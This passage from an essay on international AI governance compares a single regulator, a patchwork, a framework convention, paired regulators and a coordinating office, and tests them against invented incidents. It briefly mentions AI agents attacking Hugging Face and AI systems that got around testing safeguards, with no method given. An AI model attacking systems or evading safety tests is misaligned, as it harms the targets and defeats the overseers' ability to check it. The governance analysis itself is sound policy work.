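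The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to a common test of these national arrangements, and it happened under the American one. The testing centre had no power to order OpenAI to stop its agents. In October, three months after the attack, the White House task force told laboratories to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). California's lawsuit followed in November.

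## What arrangements lie between a single body and a patchwork?

The EU's AI Act falls between a single regulator and a patchwork because it is one law with separate supervisors. Governments could also build something in between at the international level. Researchers were outlining possible components in 2023, when most of the attention went to the idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

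Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, began with the jobs that might need doing internationally. They listed eight, from safety research to control over chips, and grouped them into four possible institutions:

- a *Commission on Frontier AI*, to build expert agreement on opportunities and risks
- an *Advanced AI Governance Organization*, to set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do
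- a *Frontier AI Collaborative*, to give poorer countries access to advanced systems
- an *AI Safety Project*, to bring researchers together with large computers and access to companies' models

This arrangement divides the work by function, and each function covers a different range of risks. The commission could study AI's effects broadly. The governance organisation would concentrate on advanced systems that pose global risks, because billions of people already use AI and no organisation could set standards for all of it. National governments would keep much of the work on privacy and bias.

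Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies and found most of them vague about what the institution would look like. They left open whether one body should combine several functions or a new one should coordinate the work of many others. Four intermediate designs are specific enough to compare.

### One assessment, many rule-makers

In the loosest design, a single scientific panel studies every kind of AI risk, while national governments and specialised agencies write the rules. This design needs no treaty. The UN created its scientific panel through a General Assembly resolution alone, and that panel is the closest successor to the commission that Ho and colleagues proposed.

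The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a role without letting them rewrite the science. Their representatives approve each report's summary line by line, but any change must be consistent with the scientists' underlying report. Maas and Villalobos cite an objection that AI governance may be too new for this method, since almost two decades of international scientific assessments came before the IPCC.

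The design's weakest point is that nobody has to act on the assessment, and governments that do may act differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all twenty addressed the same four functions in similar terms and drew on the same few international reference points, but differed in almost everything else. Of the seventeen that defined which models their rules covered, fifteen used a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea used a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. The same model could therefore be covered in one country and not in another, even though both governments had read the same scientific evidence.

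### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates a regular conference and a secretariat. Protocols add detailed duties on particular subjects, and a state can usually join the convention without joining every protocol. An AI convention might have one protocol on children and chatbots and another on frontier models, with a shared secretariat. Each state would become legally bound by ratifying the convention first and then any protocols it chose to join.

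The time between a convention and its protocol varies widely. Governments agreed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985 and its Montreal Protocol 30 months later. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention dates from 2003, but its protocol on smuggling did not take effect until 2018.

Maas and Villalobos describe Whitfield's early proposal for an AI version, with a UN framework convention and a protocol containing the first enforceable rules. An inspection authority, a parliamentary assembly and an expert panel would support them. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked governments at the General Assembly on 26 September 2026 to explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He named loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, and political and socio-economic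 disruption as the dangers, so his proposal could cover both near-term harms and catastrophic risk. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also includes the tobacco convention among its models for AI, alongside the rules for reporting disease outbreaks.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty already follows this approach, with abstract principles that each member carries out through its own laws. *Governance by Design* (2026) criticises it for placing obligations only on states, not on platforms or AI agents. A protocol could require states to impose specific duties on developers, but the states with the most important developers could decline to join it. This is the design's weakest point. The United States, for example, joined the climate convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol.

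### Two regulators with a duty to cooperate

Governments could also create one regulator for near-term harms and another for catastrophic risk, and require each to consult the other. Each would decide its own cases. Two founding treaties would set out matching duties to consult, and a written agreement would cover the details. Britain has a national version of this in its split between conduct and prudential regulation of finance. To settle conflicts, the prudential regulator can stop the conduct regulator from taking an action that might threaten financial stability.

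In a 1959 agreement, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the IAEA each promised to consult the other before starting work in which the other might have a substantial interest. That seems sensible for a subject like radiation and health, but critics have long accused the IAEA, which promotes nuclear power, of using the agreement to restrain the WHO's work on accidents such as Chernobyl. The WHO denies this. A duty to consult can become an informal veto, or look like one, if the agreement doesn't specify what happens when the two bodies disagree. Consultation is even less help with problems that neither body regards as its own, because the two can cooperate perfectly and still both ignore them.

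Governments have lately shown more interest in a frontier regulator than in the pair. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders, led by Finland and Norway, called for mandatory safety tests, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution for frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites as one reason that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. Such an institution would need partners for near-term harms, and its charter would have to require it to cooperate with them.

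### A coordinating office

The last design leaves existing agencies in place and adds a small office to connect them. Maas and Villalobos trace it to Kemp and others, who proposed a "Coordinator and Catalyser of International AI Law" to link current efforts and encourage treaties on neglected issues. In 2024, the UN's advisory committee recommended a light AI office inside the UN Secretariat. Such an office would be the "high-level conductor" that Klein and Patrick, in their Carnegie Endowment paper, worried a regime complex would lack.

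A resolution could create the office, but the agencies' own governing bodies would have to accept its procedures. The UN has coordinated disaster relief in roughly this way since 1991. Since 2005 each area of relief, such as health or shelter, has had a lead agency that is supposed to fill gaps when nobody else can. The office's weakest point is its authority, because it can call a meeting and name a lead but can't order a company to stop or make an agency spend money.

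*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to add some enforcement without a world regulator. An international organisation would certify countries that had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them, while domestic regulators would deal with the companies. National laws would restrict trade with uncertified countries, perhaps including chip exports, so the organisation itself would need no special treaty powers.

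Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits countries, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep out airlines from countries that don't meet them. Trager and colleagues would go further by making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified partner could lose its own certificate. Governments usually have to coordinate to punish a violator, but this rule would make punishment the default unless they coordinated to prevent it.

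Trager and colleagues acknowledge, though, that software is harder to control than physical goods. An aeroplane has to land somewhere, but a model can be downloaded without passing through customs. Their report focuses on frontier models but suggests that certification could also address algorithmic bias. This would probably require separate certificates, so that a country with poor hiring rules did not lose access to chips its hospitals needed.

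### The rules that connect them

All four designs depend on dull procedural rules.

The most urgent question is who leads when two mandates overlap. Under EU data protection law, the regulator in the country of a company's main European office usually leads a cross-border case. This rule is predictable, but it sent many of the largest cases to Ireland, where complaints about Facebook and Instagram from May 2018 took until the end of 2022 to decide. For frontier AI, a rule based on location would send most cases to the United States or China. It may be better to choose the lead body by what has to happen first. If a dangerous system is still running, the body for catastrophic risk could lead until it is contained, then pass the case on.

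Another rule has to settle which obligation prevails when two conflict. The North American Free Trade Agreement listed several environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions would generally override its own rules. Two strict rules can require opposite things, such as deleting chat records for privacy and keeping them for a cyberattack investigation, so preferring the stricter rule would not work. A priority clause could let investigators preserve the records of one named incident for 90 days, sealed from everyone else, while the deletion rule still applies to all other conversations.

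Secret findings need a separate channel. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that sensitive technical information requires tiered access, controlled sharing or delayed release. If testers found that a model could break into a common hospital system, the public might learn only that the model was dangerous. National agencies would learn which system was at risk, and the company that had to repair it would learn how the model could break in. The rules should also set a date when secrecy ends unless an independent reviewer extends it, so that a government can't simply keep the finding for its own hackers.

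A common incident register would give each event one number, so that reports of the same break-in from a hospital, a victim and a developer would not be counted as three events. Maas and Villalobos mention a proposal by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory with a standardised incident database and a separate registry of important AI systems. Governments and leading AI companies are starting to do part of this voluntarily. On 9 November 2026 they pledged to test powerful models and share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push*.

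Finally, an agency should not be able to block a case by ignoring it. The international rules on disease outbreaks give a country 24 hours to make an initial reply when the World Health Organization asks about a suspected outbreak. If the country then refuses help in assessing the outbreak, the organisation may tell other countries what it knows when the danger justifies doing so. A similar rule for AI could automatically pass an urgent case to another body if the lead body has not accepted it within three days.

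The deadline must require a real step, such as naming an investigator. Otherwise, an automatic acknowledgement would satisfy it. A case that passes through three bodies in turn could still lose nine days before anyone starts work, so urgent reports should go to all three at once, and the deadline should determine only which body leads.

### Three invented events

The two stronger designs, paired regulators and a coordinating office, can be tested against the same events as a single body and a patchwork. This comparison assumes that both designs have the connecting rules above and that the single body covers both kinds of risk.

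Suppose a chatbot encourages minors in forty countries to harm themselves. Each country receives three serious reports, but its regulator opens an inquiry only after five. In a patchwork, all forty regulators could wait while 120 children came to harm. If the countries shared a register, the reports would pass the threshold as soon as two countries had filed theirs. A single body would detect the pattern just as early. With two institutions, one for near-term harms and one for catastrophic risk, the near-term regulator would be the obvious one to lead.

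In a patchwork, a single regulator can still act quickly. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children, but the order did not protect users in other countries, such as France. A coordinating office could ask the regulator that acted first to share its evidence so that others did not have to start again. Governments might be unusually willing to cooperate on protecting children. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that this was a prominent theme in the first round of the UN's Global Dialogue, even though a forum open to every country struggles to agree on more than the minimum all its members will accept.

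*Testers find that a downloadable model gives serious help with cyberattacks.* Thousands of people already have copies, so no order can recall it. The useful steps are to warn defenders, repair the software at risk and ask websites to stop distributing the model. Either a single body with emergency powers or the catastrophic-risk regulator could do this in days. The pair's duty to cooperate would also help, because clinics and small companies may have built ordinary products on the model, and the near-term regulator is more likely to know who they are.

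The coordinating office could send a tiered warning within a day but would then depend on each government to act. Certification might eventually pressure a country that tolerated the distribution, though probably not before the first attacks. In a patchwork, the government whose testers made the discovery might warn only its allies.

*Banks slowly come to depend on similar AI agents.* Suppose 40 banks buy agents from eight vendors, with five banks to each vendor. Four of the vendors build on one underlying model and four on another. Two banks picked at random have about a one in ten chance of sharing a vendor, but nearly a one in two chance of sharing a model. Half the banks might therefore respond to the same false rumour by selling the same assets.

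An incident register stays empty because no child is hurt and no computer is broken into. The paired regulators could each assume that the other, or the banking supervisors, was handling the problem, and the three-day deadline would never start because nobody had filed a case. The patchwork does better than one might expect because finance has its own institutions. The Financial Stability Board warned in 2024 that reliance on a few AI suppliers could make markets move together. A coordinating office could combine the supervisors' knowledge of banks with AI testers' knowledge of models, and a registry of important systems would show which vendors used the same system.

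The times in this comparison are guesses, and they assume that governments cooperate and the bodies have enough staff.

| Event | Arrangement | Who notices | Who decides | How quickly | What may be missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and minors | Single body | Its complaints staff | Its consumer division | Weeks | Local laws and languages |
| | Patchwork | National regulators, separately | Each country | Weeks in a few, years in others | The pattern across countries |
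| | Two regulators | Near-term regulator | Near-term regulator | Weeks | Signs of more dangerous faults in the same model |
| | Coordinating office | The office, from the register | A lead national regulator, then others | One to three months | Children where regulators don't follow |
| Downloadable model | Single body | Its testers | Its director or council | Days, with emergency powers | Copies already in use |
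| | Patchwork | One country's testers | That country's government | Days there, perhaps never elsewhere | Countries that nobody warns |
| | Two regulators | Catastrophic-risk regulator | The same regulator | Days | Copies already in use |
| | Coordinating office | National testers, who tell the office | Each government | A warning in a day, action in weeks | Websites in unwilling countries |
| Similar agents in finance | Single body | Its researchers, if some know banking | Bank supervisors, on its advice | A year or more | The whole issue, if urgent cases take the staff |
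| | Patchwork | Bank supervisors | Each supervisor | Years | Shared models behind different vendors |
| | Two regulators | Possibly neither | Unclear | Years | The whole issue, since no incident starts the clock |
| | Coordinating office | Supervisors and AI testers together | Bank supervisors | Six months to a year | Lenders that nobody supervises |

The pair works best when an event clearly falls within one body's remit. The office works best when knowledge is scattered and there is time to collect it. The single body handles emergencies well, but only if its members have given it emergency powers.

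### The costs of both extremes

The main objection to these designs is that they can combine the drawbacks of centralisation with those of fragmentation. A framework convention may take years to negotiate, as a central agency would, and then let countries opt out of the most important protocol. Two regulators each need their own lawyers, plus staff to deal with the other regulator. A coordinating office over ten agencies adds another institution with its own meetings and paperwork, and companies can still argue about which agency should lead.

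Starting small and adding powers later may not fix the design either, because AI developers are unlikely to wait decades for those powers to arrive. Maas and Villalobos recount that the IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and took a leading role in non-proliferation only with the treaty of 1968. Its verification powers grew substantially again in 1997, forty years after it opened.

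The reply is that the connecting rules cost much less than new institutions, and some would save money. Ten agencies would need 45 agreements to connect every pair, but only ten if each made one with a common office. Participants also don't all have to join at once. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* considers uniform standards and binding enforcement worldwide unrealistic for now, but argues that even partial coordination helps willing participants predict one another's responses.

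Brookings compares AI governance to the internet, which runs on standards from a loose collection of organisations with no central governor. Duplication has made the internet more resilient, and Brookings expects overlapping AI efforts to serve as natural experiments too. But it acknowledges that engineers had to add much of the internet's security and privacy after it was in use. If agencies likewise postpone the rules on leadership and secrecy, they could have to negotiate them during an attack.

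They can easily test those rules beforehand. The office could send out a fictional report of a dangerous model and time how long it took for somebody to take charge. If three agencies each replied that another was responsible, the objection would hold for that arrangement, but its members could still change the rule before a real case arrived.

A drill can't make an unwilling country take part. Ho and colleagues point out that a club of like-minded states can decide more easily but may find it harder to recruit others later. That difficulty would matter more for the downloadable model than for the chatbot, because a single country outside the club could keep distributing the model.
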